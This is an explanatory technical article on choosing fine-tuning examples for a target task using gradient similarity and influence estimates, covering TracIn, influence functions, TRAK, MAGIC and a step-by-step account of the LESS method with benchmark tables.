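# Selecting fine-tuning examples for a target task by gradient similarity and influence estimates

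## Choosing fine-tuning examples for one target task

Data selection for fine-tuning means choosing which examples from a large collection to train a language model on. Developers who adapt a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, usually have far more material available than they need. Public collections of instructions with written responses contain millions of entries, from casual chat to Python exercises. For a developer who wants one skill, much of this material is irrelevant and some may do harm. Targeted selection uses a handful of examples of the wanted skill to search the collection.

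Several research groups have run the following case. A developer has a collection of about 200,000 instructions with their responses, from a dozen sources. The target task is question answering. Given a passage and a question in one of nine languages, the model must pick out the answer. The developer has nine solved examples, one per language, and enough compute to train on 10,000 examples from the collection, so they must choose which 10,000 to use. The large collection is called the *candidate pool*, the nine solved examples are the *query set* (some papers write "validation set"), and the 10,000 is the *budget*.

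Choosing examples for one target task differs from the older problem of shrinking a dataset without losing much. Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a blog post from the developers of the best-known gradient method, describes the difference as one between relevance and representativeness. A small representative subset is useful to someone who already has plenty of data for the task. Someone with only nine examples needs to find what will help with those nine in a pool of mostly unrelated data, and the selection doesn't have to represent that pool.

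### What a training example does to a model

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further on pairs of an instruction and a response, so that it answers requests instead of continuing them. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning because the model learns to reproduce the response paired with each instruction.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. For an example $z$ with instruction $x$ and response $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is usually the average over the response:

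$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ has one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. In plain gradient descent, one step on example $z$ is

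$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Real runs average the gradient over a batch of examples. With batches of 128, a common size in this literature, two passes (epochs) over 10,000 examples come to roughly 160 steps.

Most developers use the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters with small gradients can therefore still change substantially, and each step also depends on earlier examples. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, tuned a model on a random quarter of their pool with each optimiser and got an average benchmark score of 46.9 with Adam and 44.0 with plain gradient descent. Adam also complicates selection, because the direction in which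 an example moves the model is no longer simply its gradient.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources needed for training by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added alongside them. Much of this research uses Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. On that model, the LoRA configuration of Xia and colleagues has 135 million trainable parameters, just under 2% of the total, so the gradient has proportionally fewer dimensions.

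### The goal, and why search cannot reach it

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give the goal a formal statement. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the pool, $B$ the budget, $P_{\mathcal{T}}$ the distribution of examples in the target task, and $\theta_S$ the parameters after training on a subset $S$. The best subset is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S\subseteq\mathcal{D},\,|S|=B}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{\mathcal{T}}}\big[\ell(z;\theta_S)\big]$$

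The developer cannot compute this expectation, because it runs over the whole task. The average loss on the $M$ query examples $q_1,\dots,q_M$ takes its place:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S\subseteq\mathcal{D},\,|S|=B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(q_j;\theta_S)$$

Nine examples are a small sample of any task, and if they differ from the test questions, no choice of fine-tuning subset can correct the difference. Nayak and colleagues prove an error bound in which the distance between the query set and the test set is a separate term that selection does not affect. Loss is also only a proxy for what the developer ultimately wants, which is correct answers.

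Even for the second objective, direct search is far from feasible. The number of ways to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000 has more than 17,000 digits, and the only sure way to learn how good a subset is would be to train a model on it. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts one training run on 10,000 examples at about half an hour on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so one H100 could try about 17,500 subsets in a year. An efficient exact method is also unlikely to be found, because the problem is NP-hard, as *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) notes. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

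A softer version of the problem replaces the yes-or-no choice with a weight $w_i$ for each example. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, write it as two nested optimisations:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

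The inner problem trains the model on the weighted examples, and the outer problem adjusts the example weights to lower the loss on the target examples. These weights are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them too, but it requires knowing how each weight affects the trained model. Du and colleagues point out that tracing this effect through just one training step takes three backward passes (each computes a gradient) for every adjustment of the weights, which is already too much computation for large models.

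Most practical methods therefore use an estimate. They give each candidate a score that takes much less compute than a training run, then build the subset from the scores. LESS, for example, ranks candidates by how well their gradients align with those of the query examples. Xia and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of scoring candidates one at a time, which is that two copies of the same example get the same high score, although the second copy probably adds little.

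### When less data is better, and compared with what

For a single target, more data can make a model worse. Xia and colleagues found that training on the 5% of their pool selected by LESS beat training on the whole pool in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and they suspect that the rest contained irrelevant or harmful examples. Ivison and colleagues got better average results from a selected subset of over a million examples than from all 5.8 million in their pool. Studies of selection without a specific target found similar results. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models tuned on a selected 10% of the data outperformed models tuned on all of it in nearly every evaluation. The advantage seems to grow with the noise in the pool. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 selected examples beat the full data most clearly on a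 noisy pool, by 4.89 points for a Llama 3 model.

Training on a selected subset does not always beat training on the whole pool. On grade-school mathematics, Xia and colleagues' model scored 30.5 when trained on the whole pool and only 21.0 when trained on the selected 5%. The pool contains many worked mathematics problems, so keeping only 5% discarded useful data.

Beating the full pool also doesn't prove that the selection was good. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five methods that rank examples by difficulty and finds that training on about half of the data, chosen by most of these methods or at random, works nearly as well as training on all of it. Random choice often did best. If the pool is redundant, any reasonable sample will match the full pool's performance.

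A result should be compared with three baselines: a random subset of the same size, the full pool, and the model with no fine-tuning. The baselines that Xia and colleagues published for their three models, all from 2023, show why the last one is needed.

| Model | Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 51.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
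| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |

In three of the nine rows, the untuned model has the highest score. On MMLU with Mistral-7B, a selection method that reached 61 would beat both the random subset and the full pool but still score below the untuned model. Nayak and colleagues complain that papers in this area often omit the untuned baseline. They found that a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base from 2025, also scored higher on one benchmark (MMLU-Pro) without tuning than with it. They suggest that the pool may lack examples that could teach the model anything further, or that test questions may have leaked into its pretraining data.

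Xia and colleagues also tested training directly on the nine examples. On TyDiQA, this raised Llama-2-7B's score from 46.4 to 52.8, about as much as training on 13,500 random examples from the pool did, but it lowered the scores of the two stronger models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. It rarely helped on the other benchmarks.

### The pools and benchmarks that recur

Three pools account for much of the evidence on targeted selection. The oldest, used in LESS, has about 270,000 examples. Of these, 100,000 come from FLAN V2, a collection of older language-processing datasets recast as instructions, and another 100,000 are "chain of thought" examples, which include step-by-step reasoning. The rest are 55,668 conversations from Open Assistant and 15,011 examples from Dolly, which people wrote from scratch. Average response length ranges from 31 tokens in FLAN V2 to more than 200 in Open Assistant.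 The usual targets are MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, and the usual budget is 5% of the pool, or about 13,500 examples. Researchers still use this test bed. Zhao and colleagues reduce the budget to 0.5%, and *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) uses a similar set-up with the newer Llama-3.2-3B.

The largest pool comes from the datasets behind Tulu 2, an open family of instruction-tuned models trained on a curated mixture of about 326,000 examples. Ivison and colleagues took those datasets in full and removed exact duplicates, which left 5.8 million examples. Open Orca supplies 71% of the pool, and the FLAN collections supply another 23%. The group lacked the resources to compute gradients for every example, so the experiments on the full pool do not include LESS.

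The third pool is a sample of the second. Ivison and colleagues drew 200,000 examples from the unfiltered collection for their smaller experiments, and Nayak and colleagues kept the roughly 198,000 whose responses fall within a limit of 2,048 tokens. Most recent comparisons use this pool, calling it the "Tulu V2 pool", with budgets from 500 to 10,000 and five targets: BBH, Codex, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same pool and the same targets, with newer models as well as Llama-2-7B. To check whether findings carry over to other data, Nayak and colleagues repeat their experiments on 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent dataset with broader coverage of mathematics, code and safety.

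The benchmarks ask quite different things of a model, and their query sets differ in size by a factor of sixty.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Query examples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law | 285 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder academic and professional questions that need several steps of reasoning | 70 |
| TyDiQA | Find the answer to a question in a given passage, in nine languages | 9 |
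| BBH | Solve reasoning puzzles, such as logical deduction or working out the order of events | 69 or 81 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems with several steps of arithmetic | 8 |
| Codex (HumanEval) | Complete a Python function from its description | 16 |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a Wikipedia article | 500 |
| AlpacaEval | Respond to open-ended requests, with a GPT model as judge | 50 |

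BBH has two sizes because Xia and colleagues used 23 of its tasks and later groups used all 27, with three examples per task. Ivison and colleagues used SQuAD and AlpacaEval in their experiments. Nayak and colleagues dropped AlpacaEval because of its cost, and left out SQuAD and MMLU because scores on them have largely levelled off.

How much a small score difference means in these tests depends partly on how the query examples are reused and how large the test set is. Most of the query examples are the solved examples that benchmarks supply for use in prompts, so the same few examples often guide the selection and then appear in the prompt at test time. Xia and colleagues also used them to choose which checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to test. They acknowledge that nine examples could bias that choice, though they saw no effect on the comparison between methods. The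 Codex split has only 148 problems, so a single problem can move the score by about two thirds of a percentage point, whereas MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions.

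## How gradients predict an example's effect on the target loss

LESS and related methods estimate how much one small training step on a candidate example would change the loss on a query example from the gradients at the current parameters.

### One step on one candidate

Let $q$ be a query example and $z$ a candidate. Close to the current parameters $\theta$, the query loss is nearly a straight line in every direction, so its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it well:

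$$\ell(q;\theta') \approx \ell(q;\theta) + \nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$ moves the parameters by $\theta'-\theta = -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. Substituting this into the expansion gives the predicted change in the query loss:

$$\ell(q;\theta')-\ell(q;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

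A step on $z$ should lower the query loss if the inner product is positive and raise it if the inner product is negative. For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a query gradient of (1, 2).

| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 2) | Predicted fall in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.4 |
| B | (4, −2) | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 | 0.15 |

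B has the longest gradient, so training on it would change the model most. But it would not reduce the query's loss, because the second parameter's contribution cancels the first's (0.4). C's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's, yet C scores below A because its gradient is short. LESS removes the effect of length by using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which would put C first.

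The formula takes little compute because it needs one gradient per example rather than one per pair. With 200,000 candidates and nine query examples, a developer computes 200,009 gradients. Each of the 1.8 million scores is then just an inner product between a candidate's gradient and a query example's gradient.

### From one step to a whole training run

A real run visits each example several times, and the gradients change along the way. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends the estimate to the full run with a method called TracIn. It starts from an ideal case in which each step trains on one example, and defines the influence of $z$ on $q$ as the total fall in the loss on $q$ over all the steps that used $z$. The influences of all the training examples on $q$ then add up to exactly the fall in its loss over the run,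 which is 0.8 if the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2.

Replacing each actual fall with its first-order estimate gives TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Computing this sum would mean replaying the run step by step. The practical version uses only $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, with $\eta_i$ the learning rate in the stretch before checkpoint $i$:

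$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_i)$$

Garima and colleagues wanted to explain a model's predictions and find mislabelled training data, not to select data for a new run. However, they note that the checkpoint sum also estimates the influence an example would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint. The sum can therefore be used for selection, because it applies to examples the model has never trained on, including nearly every candidate in a pool.

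The choice of checkpoints affects the estimates. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled pictures using an image classifier, the 30th checkpoint flagged more deer and frogs, while the 150th flagged more trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. Late checkpoints add little, since gradients shrink once the loss flattens. In their tests on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step sum better than the final checkpoint did. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

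### Influence functions and the question of retraining

An older approach estimates how the loss on $q$ would change if the developer removed $z$ from the training set and trained again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to this problem. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd, influence functions estimate the effect of changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time.

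Suppose training has reached the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At a minimum the gradient of that average is zero. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum shifts by some small amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero, which to first order means

$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

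Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the query loss is

$$\ell(q;\hat\theta_{-z})-\ell(q;\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the target loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ was helping. If $H$ were the identity matrix, the result would be the plain inner product, up to a constant. In general, the inverse Hessian changes the ranking. Suppose the training loss in the toy example curves four times as steeply along the second parameter as along the first, so that $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The products for A, B and C become 2.5, 3 and 0.6. B, which was useless by the one-step score, now ranks first because its harmful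 push is on a parameter that the other training examples constrain tightly, and training to convergence would undo most of that push.

The Hessian also makes influence estimates hard to compute. It has one row and one column per parameter, so for the 135 million LoRA parameters that Xia and colleagues train on Llama-2-7B, it would have about 18 quadrillion entries. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of its width. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by using an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Later approximations impose a simpler structure on the Hessian, and some selection methods now use them.

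Koh and Liang compared their predictions with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the theory holds. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86, but only after they added a damping term to make the Hessian invertible.

Fine-tuned language models fit the theory's assumptions less well than that small network, because developers stop training after a few epochs, well short of a minimum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists further difficulties from earlier work. Damping and similar fixes move the estimate away from the effect it is supposed to measure, that of removing an example. That effect is itself unstable, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed can change it.

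### Datamodels and TRAK

A developer could also measure the effect of data directly by training many models on different subsets of it. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on hundreds of thousands of random subsets of a dataset and recorded how each classifier did on a given test image. They then fitted a linear model to predict this result from ones and zeros marking which training examples were in the subset. The model's weight for each example is that example's estimated influence. On new random subsets, the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outcome of real training.

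Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of a dataset of small photographs to estimate how training examples affect a model's predictions. Each model took 17 seconds to train. Fine-tuning a language model 300,000 times, at half an hour per run, would take 17 years on one H100.

TRAK, the method of Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximates datamodels with only a handful of trained models. It first replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. In this approximation, each example's gradient plays the part of its input data. A random projection then shortens the gradients to a manageable length, and the problem becomes an ordinary logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. Up to a final clean-up that sets small scores to zero, the score from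 a single model is

$$\tau(z,q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

where $\phi$ is a shortened gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for $z$. (The gradient is that of the log-odds of the correct answer, not of the loss.) The middle matrix does the job of the inverse Hessian at a much smaller size, and the last factor lowers the score of examples that the model has already mastered. Park and colleagues average the scores over models trained on different random subsets. Across image classifiers and BERT, a small language model from 2018, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, at less than a hundredth of the cost on average.

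### Where the approximations break down

The one-step formula ignores curvature, and the error grows with the size of the step. Suppose the query loss in the toy example has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The actual change in loss is then the predicted change plus half the step's squared length. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.375 instead of the predicted 0.4, while a step on B, which has a long gradient, raises the loss by 0.1 instead of leaving it unchanged. At a learning rate of 1, A lowers the loss by 1.5 instead of the predicted 4, and B raises it by 10.

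The approximation seems good for a single step at realistic learning rates. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step for a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978. That result doesn't guarantee accuracy over hundreds of steps.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidates, say the top 10,000, also assumes that their effects add up, so that the value of the set is the sum of its members' scores. Park and colleagues point out that nearly all attribution methods rely on this assumption, either explicitly, as datamodels do, or implicitly, because a first-order approximation in the examples' weights is additive.

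Adding up scores can greatly overestimate the effect of training on duplicates. Suppose the model in the toy example trains on copies of A one after another, with a curvature of 1 for both A's loss and the query's. The first copy lowers the query loss by 0.375. The second lowers it by only 0.295, because the model has already partly learned A, which makes A's gradient shorter, and the query's gradient has changed too. Ten copies together lower the loss by 1.54, while the sum of their scores predicts 4.0.

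Leave-one-out influence can underrate duplicated examples. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one of two identical examples probably changes nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal, because the other copy remains. A method that accurately estimates the effect of removal would therefore give both copies low scores, while TracIn gives both high scores. TRAK reduces this problem by training on random subsets, some of which contain only one of the copies. Methods that use TracIn-style scores usually rely on the rule that selects the training set to handle redundancy.

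Datamodels suggest that adding up the scores of individual examples can work. A purely additive predictor was almost perfect on random halves of an image dataset, so much of the error in methods that use less compute must come from poor estimates of the individual scores. But selection, unlike random sampling, gathers the examples that most resemble the query set and therefore one another, and a sum is least reliable for similar examples.

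Training in batches also makes it harder to attribute a change in loss to one example. A batch's gradient is an average, so to first order each of its $b$ members contributes $1/b$ of the inner product between its own gradient and the query gradient. Beyond first order, the members interact, and Garima and colleagues say there is no obvious way to divide the true change in loss among them. With Adam, this split is wrong even to first order, because the rescaling depends on the whole batch and on earlier ones, though LESS corrects for part of this.

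The last difficulty is that TracIn needs checkpoints from a training run that hasn't happened yet. Those checkpoints will depend on the selected data, but the selection depends on scores computed at the checkpoints. Xia and colleagues get around this by computing scores at checkpoints from warm-up training on a random part of the pool. These scores estimate how much each candidate would help a model learning from random data, which is not quite the model that will train on the selection. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) stresses that influence scores are local to the checkpoint where they are computed, and for that reason does not compare scores from different checkpoints. As training on the selected data moves the model away from the warm-up checkpoints, the scores go out of date. Rescoring during training would keep them current, but each round requires new gradients for the whole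 pool.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues proposed. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records its loss on a query. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up the scores it gave the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if both rank the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the predictions are no better than guesses. By this measure, Park and colleagues found TRAK much more accurate than TracIn and influence functions on image classifiers and BERT.

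In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested TRAK on a larger language model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on three of the four sources in the LESS pool, then removed a random 1% of the data, retrained, and tried to predict the loss on MMLU questions. Neither TRAK nor EK-FAC, a leading approximation of influence functions, did better than chance. Predictions from Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses.

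MAGIC computes the exact influence of each training example by differentiating the final query loss backward through every training step with respect to that example's weight. Its near-perfect predictions of what happens when examples are removed depend on holding all randomness fixed, including the order of the data, so that retraining differs only in the examples removed. In ordinary use, a new random seed would add variation that no data-based score can predict. Each query also takes as much computation as three to five training runs.

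Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, confirmed that exact influence is accurate on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. Using 300 retrained models for each setting, they measured correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.995 with 1% of the data removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. For an image classifier trained from scratch, they found lower correlations of 0.91 and 0.78. They then approximated influence for 500 queries using only 100 backward passes through training, and their best approximation scored about 0.55 on the language model.

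With MAGIC, one backward pass can give the influence of every training example on any weighted sum of query losses. This helps with targeted selection because the average loss over a query set is such a sum, so nine queries need no more computation than one. But MAGIC needs a run that trains on all the candidates, which developers often use selection to avoid. Its predictions are also meant for small changes to the full training set. Ilyas and Engstrom found them less accurate once they removed 20% of the data, and selecting 5% of a pool means removing 95%.

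Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the query is about. They pretrained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, to confirm that a model learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly, using plain gradient similarity and two methods that correct for curvature. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always carry the property, and how often they did varied with the setting. The experiments used pretraining, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, so the result may not transfer to fine-tuning. Still, a query's loss also depends on its vocabulary, format and topic, and a candidate can score highly because of any of these.

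Zhang and colleagues got a more favourable result from a test closer to what selection requires. They sorted their pool into ten groups by score, fine-tuned a separate model on the top 500 examples of each group and measured the query loss. Their score uses gradients from the model's output layer only. On Llama-2-7B, the order of the groups by score agreed well with their order by loss, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 across the target tasks, and LESS did about as well. Across four models and five tasks, the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 cases.

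This is compatible with the failures on Gemma-2B. Two random subsets that each omit 1% of the data have almost the same total score, so predicting which will give the lower loss requires very precise scores. The highest and lowest tenths of a pool differ far more, so even a noisy score can separate them. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 depends mainly on that coarser ordering.

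## LESS, step by step

LESS (Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search) turns TracIn's sum over checkpoints into a procedure for choosing fine-tuning data. Xia and colleagues still compare gradients at saved checkpoints, but they replace each candidate's gradient with the step that Adam would take on it, compress the vectors and ignore their length. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the selection model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. After each epoch, save the model and the optimiser's running averages.
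2. At each of the four checkpoints, compute the Adam update for every candidate in the pool and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute and compress the gradient of every query example at the same checkpoints. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between its update and the query gradients, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints.
4. Train the target model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

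LESS uses the target task only in step 3, so a developer can store the compressed updates and reuse them for every new target. Producing these updates takes up most of the computing time.

Xia and colleagues tested most of these choices by changing one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and their pool of 270,000 examples. Every score below comes from a model trained on 5% of that pool.

| How the 5% was chosen | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
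|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| LESS as described above | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| No warm-up, plain gradients | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| One checkpoint instead of four | 48.2 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 47.8 |
| Inner product instead of cosine | 47.3 | 52.3 | 37.4 | 45.7 |
| Warm-up on 25% of the pool | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |
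| Whole-pool warm-up, plain gradients | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Whole-pool warm-up, signs of gradients | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

### Warm-up training

The warm-up run supplies the checkpoints that TracIn needs and Adam's running averages, which don't exist until training has begun. With batches of 128, the four epochs take roughly 420 steps. The LoRA matrices are added alongside the attention weights and have rank 128, so each pair passes its input through only 128 intermediate values. LESS uses the warmed-up model only for scoring and starts the final training from the pretrained model.

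Without a warm-up, LESS performed about as well as random selection. Data selected using gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B led to an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full procedure. Using gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, also gave 46.2. Prior instruction tuning is evidently not enough, and Xia and colleagues conclude that the selection model must first adapt to the particular data pool it will score.

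The runs without warm-up also differed in two other ways. They used plain gradients, because a published model comes without Adam's running averages, and they took those gradients from only one set of parameters. A single warm-up checkpoint raised the average only to 47.8, so about half of the 3.1-point gain from warm-up may come from combining several checkpoints, although getting those also requires a training run.

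Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change a great deal at the start of instruction tuning and less afterwards, which would explain why a short warm-up helps so much and a longer one adds little. Warming up on 25% of the pool instead of 5% added 0.6 points, and warming up on the whole pool added another 0.6. A warm-up on the whole pool saves no compute, since it already means training on everything. But the 5% of examples selected after that warm-up gave a better model (50.5) than training on the whole pool (49.6), so a developer who cares only about quality might still consider it.

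### The update that each candidate would cause

In the one-step formula, the query gradient describes how the query loss responds to a change in the parameters, and the candidate's gradient represents that change. Adam's update differs from the plain gradient, so only the candidate's gradient needs correcting.

For a candidate $z$ with gradient $g=\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, let $m$ and $v$ be the running averages of gradients and squared gradients that the optimiser had saved after $t$ steps. If the next batch contained only $z$, Adam would move the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma(z,\theta)$, where

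$$\Gamma(z,\theta)=\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v+\epsilon}},\qquad \hat m=\frac{\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}},\qquad \hat v=\frac{\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}$$

All operations apply to each parameter separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly older values fade from the averages, and Nayak and colleagues use the common values of 0.9 and 0.999. The denominators $1-\beta^{t+1}$ correct for starting the averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

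With $\beta_1=0.9$, the candidate's gradient $g$ gets one tenth of the weight in $\hat m$, and the average from the warm-up run, which is the same for every candidate, gets the rest. The candidate's gradient can still largely determine $\hat m$, because it comes from a single example and may be much longer than the average, which combines many batches whose individual gradients partly cancel.

A simpler alternative is to keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Adam's update is close to this early in training, before it has much history. On the first step, $\hat m=g$ and $\hat v=g^2$, so each entry of the update is $+1$ or $-1$. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that fine-tuning might stay in this early phase throughout. For the toy candidates of the previous section, the signs are (1, 1) for A and C and (1, −1) for B. Their inner products with the query gradient (1, 2) are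 3 for A and C and −1 for B. A and C now have the same score, and B, which was neutral under plain gradient descent, looks harmful.

With warm-up on the whole pool, the Adam update averaged 50.5, the plain gradient 49.7 and the signs 47.8. Signs are clearly worse, but the evidence for the Adam update over the plain gradient is much weaker. Most of the Adam update's lead comes from BBH, and the plain gradient scored slightly higher on TyDiQA. In a separate experiment with a single random seed, Xia and colleagues ran the Adam version again with the same warm-up and vector size and got 49.7. The same configuration therefore varied by 0.8 points, which equals the Adam update's average lead over the plain gradient.

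### Compressing the vectors

Each update still has 135 million entries, one for every LoRA parameter. LESS compresses it to 8,192 numbers, about 16,000 times fewer, using a random projection. This multiplies the update by a matrix whose entries are each randomly chosen to be $+1$ or $-1$, so each resulting number is the sum of all the update's entries after about half of them, chosen at random, have changed sign.

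Inner products survive this treatment for a simple reason. Let $a$ and $b$ be two vectors and $r$ a vector of random signs. Then

$$(r\cdot a)(r\cdot b)=\sum_i a_i b_i+\sum_{i\neq j} r_i r_j\,a_i b_j$$

because $r_i^2=1$. Each term in the second sum is as likely to keep its sign as to flip it, so on average the second sum is zero and only the inner product $a\cdot b$ remains. One sign vector gives a very noisy estimate, but the average over $d$ of them has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt d$ when $a$ and $b$ have length 1. That is 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions and 0.031 for 1,024. How much such errors matter depends on how close together the candidates' similarities lie.

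The matrix would have 1.1 trillion entries, so Xia and colleagues use software from the TRAK project that generates it in pieces during the multiplication. The same matrix must compress both candidates and queries, or comparing their compressed vectors would be meaningless.

Larger projections gave better selections, with average scores rising from 48.4 with 1,024 dimensions to 48.8 with 2,048, 49.2 with 4,096 and 49.7 with 8,192. Each average comes from one seed, again with warm-up on the whole pool. The differences between neighbouring sizes are smaller than the variation just described, though the theory predicts the steady rise. Even the smallest projection scored more than two points above random selection. MMLU scores barely changed with projection size, while BBH rose from 39.3 to 41.3.

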